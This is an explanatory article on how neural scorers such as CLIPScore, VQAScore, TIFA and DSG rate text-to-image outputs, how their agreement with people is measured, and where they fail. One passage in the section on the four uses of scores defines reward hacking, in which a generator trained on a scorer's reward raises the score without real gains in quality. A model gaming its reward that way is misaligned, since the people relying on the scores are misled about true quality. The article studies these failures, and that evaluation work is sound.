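# Automatic scoring of generative models by neural reward functions, and how CLIP-style and VQA-style scorers fail

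## What an automatic scorer does and how it is checked against people

Automatic scoring of generative models uses one neural network to rate the output of another. The network being evaluated, called the *generator*, turns a written prompt into an image or a text. The *scorer* takes the prompt and the output and returns a number meant to represent the output's quality. Researchers use scorers because people cannot look at every output. For one comparison of two methods in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) generated 258,048 images in about 100 hours of processor time. Three people provided 6,371 labels for the study, roughly one for every forty images.

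Two designs are common for scoring images. A CLIP-style scorer uses the CLIP model to encode the image and the prompt separately, then measures how similar the two encodings are. A VQA-style (visual question answering) scorer asks one or more questions about the image to a vision-language model, a network that takes in pictures and answers in words. Both agree with people often enough to be useful, but their mistakes follow patterns that start to matter once somebody acts on the scores.

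### One prompt, many images

The usual text-to-image generator is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in a few dozen steps, with the prompt steering the process. A number called the *seed* fixes the starting noise. The same prompt with the same seed and settings gives the same image again. Change the seed and a different image appears, which may get the prompt right where the first one got it wrong. The seed matters a lot. Bhatnagar drew images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 398 prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions. A single image was correct for 41.2% of the prompts, but among 16 images at least one was correct for 75.6%. (Two automatic scorers made these verdicts, and both had to pass an image.)

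*Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang and Wan, 2025) describes the standard procedure for benchmarking a generator. The generator makes an image $I_i$ for each prompt in a list $p_1, \ldots, p_N$, the scorer $J$ computes $s_i = J(p_i, I_i)$ for each image, and the average of the $N$ scores is the generator's result. A leaderboard ranks several generators by their averages.

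Many evaluations generate only one image per prompt, so the ranking depends partly on the random seed. Zhang and Wan ran four generators on 1,000 prompts with three seeds. Under two of the three scorers they tried, a pair of generators changed order from one seed to another. Those pairs were always less than a point apart, so the result is mostly a reason not to read much into small gaps.

### Four uses of the score

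People use scores to report benchmark results, choose one output among several, supply the reward in training, and choose between models. Benchmark reporting tolerates a good deal of scorer error. If the scorer rates one image too high and the next too low, the errors largely cancel in an average over hundreds of prompts, and a reader who knows that a scorer's results are five points too low can adjust for it.

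Scoring errors matter more when a scorer is used to choose among outputs. *Best-of-N* means producing N outputs for a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score, and a scorer used this way is called a *verifier*. Its errors don't average out, because the user receives only one image. The image with the highest score is either good or overrated by the verifier, and each extra candidate is another chance for an overrated image to be chosen.

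Accuracy on random images is therefore not enough to judge a scorer that will be used on selected ones. Bhatnagar found that a VQA-style scorer passed 34.7% of the images that people had labeled wrong when a similar verifier had picked each image from a set of 16, but only 18.8% when each came from a single draw. The single draws came from a version of the generator with further training, so selection may not account for the whole difference. Still, a wrong image that a verifier has ranked above fifteen others is likely to be wrong in a way that similar scorers miss.

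In reinforcement learning, the generator produces images, the scorer's output serves as the reward, and training adjusts the generator to produce high-reward images more often. If the scorer consistently overrates some feature, the generator learns to produce that feature for every later user. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising the score raises it without the corresponding improvement in true quality.

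A common safeguard is to keep some scorers out of training. In one task, *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) used PickScore and CLIP Score as rewards and three other scorers, including HPS-v2.1 and ImageReward, only for evaluation. But *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) explains that the original HPS is a CLIP model further trained on human choices, so a held-out scorer from that family can miss the same errors as the reward.

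Choosing between models, like reporting, relies on average scores, but averaging does not cancel the error if the scorer underrates one generator's images more than another's. That error can change the choice, because the difference in scores is often small. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that papers usually claim gains of 2 to 3 points on GenEval, a popular benchmark of short prompts. A wrong choice has a lasting effect, since whoever makes it gets that model's outputs from then on.

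### What the number should predict

*True quality* means how careful human raters would judge an output, which depends on the question they are asked. Prompt alignment is whether the image shows what the prompt describes. Visual quality is whether the image is well made, regardless of the prompt. Human preference is which image people would rather have, and it mixes the other two in unspecified proportions. For example, a sharp, well-lit photograph of two dogs fails the prompt "three dogs", but many people might prefer it to a smeared picture of three.

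Automatic scorers measure different things, and it is misleading to read one kind of score as another. *GenEval* (2023) notes that scorers trained on human choices combine looks, realism and alignment with the prompt into one number, so a low score does not reveal what went wrong. Scorers that measure only alignment cannot separate two images that match the prompt equally well, even when one is plainly uglier, as examples in *DynEval* (2026) show. Older measures such as the Fréchet inception distance (FID) cannot judge a single image, because they compare the statistics of a large batch of generated images with those of a batch of real ones. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *WeGenBench* that these measures also ignore the prompt.

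Studies that collect human labels also have to separate alignment from looks. Kamath and colleagues asked raters two yes/no questions, one about alignment and one about whether the objects were well formed. They needed only the first answer, but asked the second question so that raters would not mark an image down on alignment because it looked bad. Liang and colleagues had people judge looks and alignment in separate rounds, and allowed ties only for alignment, since two images can both satisfy a prompt completely.

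Even then, raters differ. In Kamath and colleagues' study, the three raters of an image gave the same answer 85.1% of the time on GenEval's simple prompts. Raters agree less on vaguer tasks. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well generators picture abstract concepts, the average correlation between two human raters was only 0.62 (1 would be perfect agreement). The automatic scorer's correlation with the human ratings was 0.36, which is weak, but it could not have reached 1 when the raters themselves disagreed.

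How well a scorer agrees with people also depends on how those people are questioned. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected more than 100,000 annotations using four different ways of questioning raters, and a scorer that did well with one could do worse with another. A claim that a scorer "agrees with people" is therefore incomplete without the question those people answered.

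### Correlation, pairwise accuracy and AUROC

*Correlation* measures whether high scores go with high human ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line. Spearman correlation replaces every value with its rank, so it depends only on order and suits scorers whose numbers have no natural unit. Kasaei and colleagues computed Spearman correlations between twelve scorers and human alignment ratings, on eight kinds of prompt and 2,400 images from older generators. VQAScore, which is computed by giving a vision-language model a single yes/no question, ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 depending on the kind of prompt. A scorer of aesthetic appeal, which doesn't use the prompt, ranged from 0.04 to 0.20. Its low correlations don't show that it measures appeal badly, because the human ratings were of alignment.

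*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of image pairs in which the scorer gives the higher number to the image that people preferred. Guessing gets 50%. The figure depends on how near-ties are handled, so *Omni-Reward* (2025) has two settings, one that forces a winner and a harder one that allows "tie" as an answer. It also depends on which pairs are used. GenAI-Bench, a widely used set, has about 1,700 pairs. For *RubricRM* (2026), three experts relabelled them, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which all three agreed with the original label. This removes mistakes but probably many hard pairs too, so accuracy on the cleaned set likely overstates how good a scorer is.

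Recent vision-language models do fairly well on such measures. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), one such model reached 0.74 to 0.79 on Kendall's accuracy, which likewise measures how often two orderings agree, and its scores correlated with people's about as well as people's scores correlated with each other. But it was too lenient on visible defects such as unreadable text.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when people label each image simply correct or incorrect. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose three correct images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three incorrect ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect image, the correct one scores higher in all but the pair scoring 0.4 and 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing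 would give 0.5. On the prompts of the newer GenEval 2 benchmark, Kamath and colleagues report AUROCs of 94.5%, 92.4% and 91.6% for three ways of questioning the same vision-language model.

AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it does not depend on the threshold between pass and fail. But the threshold affects how many verdicts are right. In the example, the scorer judges four of the six images correctly with a threshold of 0.5, and five with a threshold of 0.35.

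The usual AUROC calculation also pools images from different prompts. Suppose the images scored 0.9 and 0.8 come from an easy prompt and are both correct, those scored 0.3 and 0.2 come from a very hard prompt and are both wrong, and those scored 0.7 and 0.4 come from a third prompt, for which only the 0.4 image is correct. The verifier's choice matters only for the third prompt, where it picks the wrong image, yet its AUROC is 0.89.

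### Right about images, wrong about models

Every check so far concerns single images or pairs of them. A leaderboard concerns averages, and good agreement on images does not guarantee the right order of generators. Suppose two generators make 100 images each, and a scorer passes or fails every image:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct images, according to people | 80 | 75 |
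| Correct images that the scorer passes | 68 | 72 |
| Incorrect images that the scorer passes | 2 | 3 |
| Benchmark score | 70 | 75 |

The scorer agrees with people on 180 of the 200 images, or 90%. Yet it puts B, the worse generator, five points ahead of A, because it marks 12 of A's correct images as wrong and only 3 of B's. It may handle A's style badly.

A short formula shows when this can happen. Let $q$ be the true share of correct images, $a$ the share of correct images that the scorer passes, and $b$ the share of incorrect images that it passes. The benchmark score is then

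$$r = qa + (1-q)b.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every generator, and $a$ is larger than $b$, then $r$ rises with $q$ and the generators are ranked correctly. This is true even of a poor scorer. One that passes 70% of correct and 30% of incorrect images from both generators would give A 62 and B 60 on average, which is the right order, even though its agreement on single images is only 70%. If $a$ or $b$ differs between generators, the ranking may be wrong.

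The rate at which a scorer wrongly rejects correct images can differ between the systems being compared. Bhatnagar compared images that a verifier had picked out of 16 with single images from a generator trained with reinforcement learning. People judged 70.4% of the picked images and 75.9% of the single ones correct, a gap of 5.5 points. A scorer built on an object detector passed 78.9% of the correct picked images but 89.7% of the correct single ones, and it measured a gap of 10.8 points. A VQA-style scorer measured a negligible gap.

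Researchers compute the agreement between human and automatic scores at two levels. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), which concerns text generators, gives the formulas. To get the sample-level figure, researchers correlate the human and automatic scores across the models' outputs for each prompt, then average those correlations over all prompts. To get the system-level figure, they average each model's human and automatic scores over all prompts, then correlate the averages across models.

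Scorers that perform similarly on pairs of images can differ widely in how well they rank generators. Liang and colleagues tested scorers of visual appeal on both tasks, using 16 generators for the ranking. On pairs, HPSv3, a scorer trained on human preferences, had an AUROC of 0.60, and their own method had 0.63. On the ranking, the correlations with people were 0.24 and 0.83, respectively. Similarly, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites earlier work on language-model judges in which a judge's bias distorted rankings although its accuracy was high.

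An automatic scorer can also rank models much as people do while agreeing with them only weakly on single items. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), which tests whether generated images stay physically consistent as the viewpoint moves, the automatic ranking of six generators differed from the human ranking only in the last two places, though one of the measures behind it had a correlation of about 0.35 with human judgments on single items. An error that is the same for every model also leaves the ranking unchanged. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translating the text in images, two automatic scorers rated all four candidate models too high, by just under two points on average, but both ranked them in the same order as people did. With four models, however, a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human one, so a perfect rank correlation there is weaker evidence than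 it seems.

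## How CLIP-style scorers compare an image with its prompt

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021 as a general way to recognise what a picture shows. Other researchers later turned it into a scorer. The image encoder converts a picture into a list of numbers, or vector, and the text encoder converts text into a vector of the same length. Training moves a picture's vector close to its caption's vector, so the closeness between the vectors of a generated picture and its prompt can serve as a score.

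### Training by matching captions to pictures

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly because the text people put with images varies so much. They then switched to an easier task, matching each image in a batch to its caption.

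A batch contains $N$ pairs, and $N$ was 32,768 in the original training. The encoders produce image vectors $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ and text vectors $y_1, \ldots, y_N$, all scaled to length 1. The product $s_{ij} = x_i \cdot y_j$ is then the cosine of the angle between image $i$ and caption $j$. It equals 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Of the $N^2$ cosines in a batch, $N$ belong to real pairs and the rest to mismatches. Training raises the cosines of the real pairs and lowers the others by minimising the loss

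$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption $i$. The loss is called symmetric because both directions count equally.

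The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in cosine matters. Suppose a batch has only two captions, and an image has a cosine of 0.31 with its own caption and 0.26 with the other. At $\tau = 0.07$, the starting value, the right caption gets a probability of 67%. Training adjusts $\tau$ along with the networks, and Radford and colleagues stopped it from falling below 0.01. At 0.01, the same gap gives the right caption a probability of 99.3%.

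After training, images and texts share one vector space, so the scorer can compare any text with any image, including pairs that never occurred in the training data.

### From the cosine to CLIPScore

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used this space to judge captions written by machines. Most earlier measures compared a machine's caption with several that people had written for the same image. CLIPScore needs only the image and the caption. For an image vector $v$ and a text vector $c$,

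$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0).$$

To evaluate image generators, researchers use the same formula with the prompt in place of the caption. The maximum turns a negative cosine into 0, although Hessel and colleagues never observed one. Their cosines ranged from roughly 0 to 0.4, so they multiplied by 2.5 to stretch that range to about 0 to 1.

Suppose a prompt has a cosine of 0.26 with image A and 0.31 with image B. Depending on the paper, the result appears as any of these:

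| Scale | Image A | Image B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| CLIPScore (2.5 × cosine) | 0.65 | 0.775 | 0.125 |
| 100 × cosine | 26 | 31 | 5 |

Many papers on image generation report the cosine multiplied by 100 and also call it a CLIP score. This habit may come from CLIP's training, which multiplies the cosines by up to 100. When the cosine is positive, dividing this score by 40 gives the CLIPScore, so both scales rank images the same way. A gain of one point on the 100-point scale is a gain of 0.025 in CLIPScore.

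Papers also give different ranges for the score. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives 0 to 2.5, the range the formula allows. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 0 to 1, which is about where real scores fall.

Even on the same scale, two scores may not be comparable, because CLIP comes in many versions and papers use different settings. A score is hard to interpret unless the paper reports both. Hessel and colleagues used the ViT-B/32 version and warned that the factor of 2.5 suits only that version. They also put the words "A photo depicts" before every caption, which slightly improved agreement with people's judgments. *Linear Alignment of Vision-language Models for Image Captioning* (2023) defines a variant that omits the factor and transforms the image's vector before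 the comparison.

The loss may explain why real cosines occupy such a narrow band. At $\tau = 0.01$, a caption whose cosine with the image is 0.15 higher than that of each of the other 32,767 captions in a full batch already gets a probability of 99%. Pushing the cosines further apart would barely lower the loss.

A single score is hard to interpret because the scores fall in such a narrow band. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) compared the scores that a larger CLIP model gave to right and wrong images for the same text, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. The test was hard because the wrong images shared some content with the text, but scoring a generated image that gets one detail of its prompt wrong is hard for the same reason.

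### Why the matching task seldom needs word order

A model can usually pick out an image's caption from thousands of random ones by recognising the main things in the picture. If a photograph is captioned "a black dog chasing two white cats", few other captions in the batch will mention both a dog and cats, so recognising those animals is nearly enough to find the right one. The number of cats, the colours and the direction of the chase would matter only if the batch also contained a similar caption, such as "two white cats chasing a black dog".

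A caption and such a twin rarely land in the same batch. If the 400 million pairs include exactly one twin for a caption and the batches are random, the chance that the two share a batch during one pass through the data is about 1 in 12,200. Radford and colleagues made 32 passes, which raises the chance to about 1 in 380. Even a caption with a hundred twins would have only about a one-in-four chance of sharing a batch with any of them during training.

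An early trial by Radford and colleagues fits this explanation. They represented each text as a *bag of words*, a list of its words with no record of their order. A model trained to match images with these lists still learned to recognise objects, and did so four times as efficiently as a model trained to predict the words.

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested how well trained models could match captions with images after the words in the captions were shuffled. On two standard datasets, most models lost little accuracy. They also lost little when the images were cut into strips or squares and rearranged. A model can therefore do well at CLIP's training task, and at the usual tests of it, without using word order or the layout of the scene.

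### Tests with rearranged captions

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, designed a test in which word order is all that separates the captions. Each of its 400 examples has two images and two captions made of the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model earns the text score for an example if it picks the right caption for both images. It earns the image score if it picks the right image for both captions, and the group score if it does both. The results, as percentages of the examples, were:

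| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75 | 10.5 | 8 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 16.7 |

The image score is the most relevant to generators, because it compares different images against a fixed prompt. CLIP's image score was far below chance, which a weak response to word order can explain. If two captions have almost the same vector, the image closer to one is usually closer to the other too, so CLIP picks the same image for both and fails the example. Someone guessing at random picks different images half the time and is right in half of those cases, and so passes a quarter of the examples.

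Winoground is small, though, and its examples test more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual text. One caption describes a zebra by the first and last letters of its name, so a model can fail that example for reasons that have little to do with sentence structure.

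Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a much larger and narrower test, with more than 50,000 cases. In some, the model had to choose between a correct relation and its reverse, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In others, the wrong caption had the two objects' attributes swapped, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP was right in 62% of these.

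The researchers also tested whether CLIP could pick out an image's original caption when it was mixed with four rearranged versions. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. CLIP succeeded 46% of the time on one dataset and 59% on the other, so the "bag of words" description is somewhat exaggerated. But many of the rearranged captions were gibberish, which a model can reject without connecting it to the picture.

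As a remedy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further with *hard negatives*, wrong examples that closely resemble the right ones. They added a caption with swapped words for every image and put similar images in the same batch. Accuracy rose to 81% on relations and 71% on attributes, and to 86% and 91% on the two word-order tests. The new training captions resembled the wrong answers in the tests, so part of the gain may come from learning to spot altered sentences.

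Results in Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, support that suspicion. On the swapped captions in SugarCrepe, a benchmark whose wrong captions are fluent and sensible, the same retrained model scored 75%, only 13 points above CLIP's 62%.

### Information that the cosine misses

Koishigarina and colleagues also investigated where CLIP loses the information about which attribute belongs to which object. The encoders might never record it, or they might record it in a way that the cosine does not reflect.

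In one experiment, CLIP had to match computer-generated scenes of two animals with different attributes to either the correct caption or one with the attributes swapped. It chose correctly 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Linear classifiers trained to identify a given animal's attribute, out of eight, from a single vector were right 95% of the time with image vectors and 100% with text vectors, compared with about 12% for guessing.

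Each vector therefore contains the information, but the two encoders represent it differently, and their cosine is high only when the vectors match. Multiplying the text vector by one learned matrix, with both encoders unchanged, raised accuracy at choosing the right caption from 50% to 94%. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions for real photographs, a matrix trained on photographs raised accuracy from 62% to 74%. It also made recognition of single objects slightly worse.

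In pictures of simple coloured shapes, the classifiers' accuracy on image vectors fell from about 90% with two objects to around 60% with many. Comparing the vectors better cannot recover details that the image encoder has left out.

*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports, citing earlier work, that bag-of-words behaviour persists in larger CLIP models and in the newer SigLIP. Like CLIP, SigLIP has two encoders, but its loss classifies each image-caption pair in the batch separately as a match or a mismatch. This doesn't make the mismatched captions any more similar to the right one, so the argument about twins still applies.

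Negation causes a related failure. CLIP-style scorers give "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" nearly identical vectors, partly because people seldom write captions about what a picture lacks. Training on artificial captions with negation can make matching worse. After such training, some of the models in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem* matched queries with unrelated images.

### Long prompts and large pictures

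CLIP's text encoder limits the number of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, that it accepts. Radford and colleagues give the limit as 76, but the released models accept 77. Two of these mark the start and end of the text, which leaves 75 for the prompt, or roughly 50 to 60 English words.

Software that runs CLIP commonly discards everything in a prompt after the first 75 tokens. Suppose a 120-token prompt describes a kitchen and asks for a green kettle only in its last sentence. Leaving out the kettle doesn't lower the image's score, because CLIP never receives that sentence. Best-of-N doesn't help, because each image gets the same score whether or not the prompt asks for the kettle.

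CLIP can fail on prompts well under the 75-token limit. In Winoground, its text score was 35.3% on captions with one main statement, such as "water is in a bottle", but 18.5% on those with two, such as "left is blue and right is red". Its image score fell from 13% to 3.7%. People, by contrast, did better on the captions with two statements. Shortening a prompt to fit the limit gets all of it into the encoder, but does not ensure that every requirement affects the score.

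Images also lose detail. ViT-B/32 takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 patches. The standard preparation shrinks an image until its shorter side is 224 pixels, then keeps only the central square. An image twice as wide as it is high loses a quarter of its width on each side. An object mentioned in the prompt may be cropped out or become too small to recognise.

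### Where a coarse score is enough

CLIPScore is fast enough for large studies. In 2021, Hessel and colleagues scored about 4,000 image-text pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, the 258,048 images in Bhatnagar's study would take a little over an hour. Because the models are public and the calculation involves no random sampling, anyone who uses the same model and prepares the inputs the same way should get the same score, apart from rounding.

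CLIPScore works well when the mismatch between image and caption is large. Hessel and colleagues tested it on pairs of captions for the same image. When people had written both captions and one was wrong for the image, CLIPScore scored the correct one higher 99.3% of the time. When the captions differed in one noun phrase, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", it did so 87.2% of the time. When both captions were correct but people preferred one, its scores matched their preference 56.5% of the time, little better than chance.

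Memorised training images probably do not explain the good results. Hessel and colleagues collected 250 of their own photographs that had never been online, and in 86% of cases CLIPScore chose the caption that most human judges preferred. But all these tests concern captions for existing pictures, so they give less assurance about generated images, where the error may be an extra finger or one dog too many.

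A fast, coarse score is well suited to filtering data. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) notes that the creators of LAION-2B, a public training set, used OpenAI's CLIP to filter its two billion image-text pairs. Such a filter can still be useful despite many individual mistakes if it removes most of the pairs whose text is unrelated to the image. But some of its mistakes are systematic, because written words inside an image can raise the score.

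CLIPScore is also still used for its original purpose, evaluating captions. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) examines how well it works for captions in several languages, and *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* uses it as one measure of descriptions of traffic scenes. In work on generators, CLIP is still used as a training reward and as the basis of scorers such as HPS. Researchers also still compare generators by average CLIPScore, although the resulting rankings can be unstable.

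CLIP also serves as a verifier during generation. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (Gao, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that build an image in steps, from general content to details. At each step, a search program scores several unfinished images and continues with the highest-scoring ones. For the prompt "a potted plant and a donut", an early version may show only some kind of plant, so a rough measure of overall content is useful then.

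Gao and colleagues compared eight verifiers. They describe CLIP-like models as better at judging overall properties such as colour and style. Rules based on a segmentation model, which marks out the objects in an image, are described as more precise about which objects are present and where. Because these strengths differ, they also tried combining the rankings from several verifiers.

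## How VQA-style scorers question an image

Unlike CLIP, a VQA-style scorer processes the picture and the prompt together. This takes longer than comparing two vectors, but the model can use the prompt's grammar, so "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" can get different scores for the same picture. Some scorers put the whole prompt into one question, while others split it into many.

### One question for the whole prompt

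Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, introduced VQAScore, which asks a single question. A template inserts the prompt into the sentence "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." A vision-language model chooses its answer by assigning a probability to every word it could produce next, and VQAScore is the probability of "Yes". For an image $i$, a prompt $t$ and the question $q(t)$ made from it,

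$$\text{VQAScore}(i, t) = P(\text{“Yes”} \mid i,\, q(t)).$$

The probability of "Yes" allows finer comparisons than the answer itself. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.71 for one image and 0.96 for another, it would answer "Yes" both times, but VQAScore ranks the second image higher.

Any vision-language model that reveals its answer probabilities can compute the score. Lin and colleagues tried existing models, including LLaVA-1.5, and trained one of their own, CLIP-FlanT5. LLaVA-1.5 processes the image before the question, so it represents the image the same way whatever the question is. In CLIP-FlanT5, the question can influence how the model represents the image. On Winoground, the test in which two captions use the same words in a different order, the results were:

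| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (ViT-L/14) | 27.8 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| VQAScore with LLaVA-1.5 | 45.5 | 41.3 | 29.8 |
| VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 46.0 |

People reach a group score of 85.5, so VQAScore was still far from human performance, but it was well above CLIPScore and chance.

Both of these vision-language models receive the picture through a CLIP image encoder, so the encoder's output must contain much of what CLIPScore misses. This fits Koishigarina and colleagues' finding that CLIP's vectors contain information that their cosine does not reflect. The comparison is not exact, because the vision-language models get a vector for each patch of the picture, while CLIPScore uses one vector for the whole picture.

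We can't tell from the score on a single question which part of the prompt the image doesn't match. If an image for "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" gets a VQAScore of 0.30, the problem could be the bicycles, the cows or their positions.

### Splitting the prompt into many questions

TIFA (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) splits the prompt into parts and checks each one. A language model, GPT-3 in the original version, lists the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each, along with the expected answers. For the element "three" in "a photo of three dogs", the questions are "are there three dogs?", with the choices yes and no, and "how many dogs are there?", with the choices 1, 2, 3 and 4.

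A second language model then answers the questions from the prompt alone, and TIFA drops any question on which the two models disagree. When people checked 1,000 of the remaining questions, they found only 7 unreasonable. Finally, a vision-language model answers the questions from the image. If $a_i$ is the expected answer to question $i$ and $\hat a_i$ is the model's answer, the score is the share of the $N$ questions on which they match:

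$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat a_i = a_i].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the answers match and 0 when they don't.

Hu and colleagues' benchmark has about six questions per prompt. With six questions, a score can take only seven values, so scores will often tie when a verifier chooses among 16 images. TIFA is also slow, though still faster than generating the images. The recommended model took 1.6 seconds per image when it handled the questions one at a time. At that rate, scoring the 258,048 images in Bhatnagar's study would take almost five days, compared with a little over an hour for CLIPScore.

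### Questions that depend on other questions

Questions asked independently can produce contradictory answers. For example, a vision-language model may answer "no" when asked whether there is a motorcycle in the picture, then "yes" when asked whether the motorcycle is blue. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSG, a scorer that prevents this by recording which questions depend on which.

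A language model builds the graph in three steps. It breaks the prompt into small facts, such as "there is a motorcycle" and "the motorcycle is blue". It turns every fact into a yes/no question whose expected answer is "yes". Then it links each question to its parents, the questions that must have a positive answer for it to make sense. If the answer to a parent is "no", DSG counts the dependent question as "no" too. With $\hat a_i = 1$ for "yes" and 0 for "no", the corrected answers $b_i$ and the score are

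$$b_i = \hat a_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents}(i)} b_j, \qquad \text{DSG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i.$$

A question without parents keeps its original answer. Suppose the prompt is "a blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" and the image shows the doors but no motorcycle:

| Question | Parents | Model's answer | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a motorcycle? | none | no | no |
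| Is the motorcycle blue? | motorcycle | yes | no |
| Are there doors? | none | yes | yes |
| Is the paint on the doors chipped? | doors | yes | yes |
| Is the motorcycle parked by the doors? | motorcycle, doors | yes | no |

The raw answers give 0.8, a high score for an image that lacks its main subject. The corrected answers give 0.4.

Cho and colleagues measured the effect of the correction with PaLI, a vision-language model from Google. Its answers matched people's 73.8% of the time with the correction and 65.2% without it. But the correlation between the total score and people's ratings of whole images was almost the same, 0.571 with the correction and 0.570 without. The graph is therefore mainly useful for finding which part of a prompt a generator got wrong, rather than for ranking images.

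DSG also produces fewer duplicate questions than TIFA. In an expert check on 30 prompts, 97.5% of DSG's questions were unique, compared with 65.4% of TIFA's. TIFA's duplicates are partly deliberate, because Hu and colleagues wrote two questions per element so that one awkward wording would not decide the result. Cho and colleagues object that duplicates give some parts of the prompt extra weight.

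### Soft-TIFA and the choice of average

TIFA and DSG don't account for the vision-language model's confidence in its answers. Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues designed for GenEval 2, combines TIFA's many questions with VQAScore's answer probabilities. The benchmark uses templates to generate prompts from atoms (objects, attributes, counts and relations). The same templates supply one question per atom, so no language model has to write the questions.

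Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the expected answer for atom $i$. The expected answer is "yes" for some questions and a word such as "four" for others. Soft-TIFA has an arithmetic and a geometric version:

$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{GM} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{1/N}.$$

The prompt "two green turtles and a dog" has four atoms. For an image with three green turtles and a dog, the probabilities might be 0.98 for the turtles, 0.97 for the dog, 0.96 for the colour and 0.10 for the number. The arithmetic mean is 3.01/4, or 0.75, which is a fair estimate of the share of atoms that are right. The geometric mean is the fourth root of 0.0913, or 0.55. If all four probabilities were 0.75, both means would be 0.75. The geometric mean therefore separates an image with one clear mistake from an image with mild uncertainty about every atom,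 which the arithmetic mean cannot do. It also suits the strict standard that one wrong atom makes the whole image wrong.

With the geometric mean, one failed atom lowers the score less as prompts get longer. If one atom has a probability of 0.10 and all others have 1, the score is 0.46 for a prompt with three atoms but 0.79 for one with ten. A flawed image for a long prompt can therefore score higher than a correct image for a short one. This doesn't affect best-of-N, because all candidates share the same prompt, so the geometric mean ranks them exactly as the product of the probabilities would.

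On GenEval 2, with Qwen3-VL answering the questions for every scorer, the geometric version of Soft-TIFA had an AUROC of 94.5%, compared with 93.0% for the arithmetic version, 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. Most of Soft-TIFA's lead over VQAScore came from images generated from prompts that a language model had expanded with extra detail, although the scorers still compared these images with the original prompts. On these images, Soft-TIFA had an AUROC of 94.4% and VQAScore 90.5%. On images generated from the original prompts, the gap was smaller, at 94.2% to 93.5%. When GPT-4o was the vision-language model, VQAScore did slightly better than Soft-TIFA, at 91.2% to 90.6%.

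Human raters labeled images from eight generators, covering half of the benchmark, by marking each atom of the prompt as right or wrong. An image counted as correct only if every atom was right. Kamath and colleagues used one rater per image because three raters had agreed completely 91% of the time in a pilot of 200 items.

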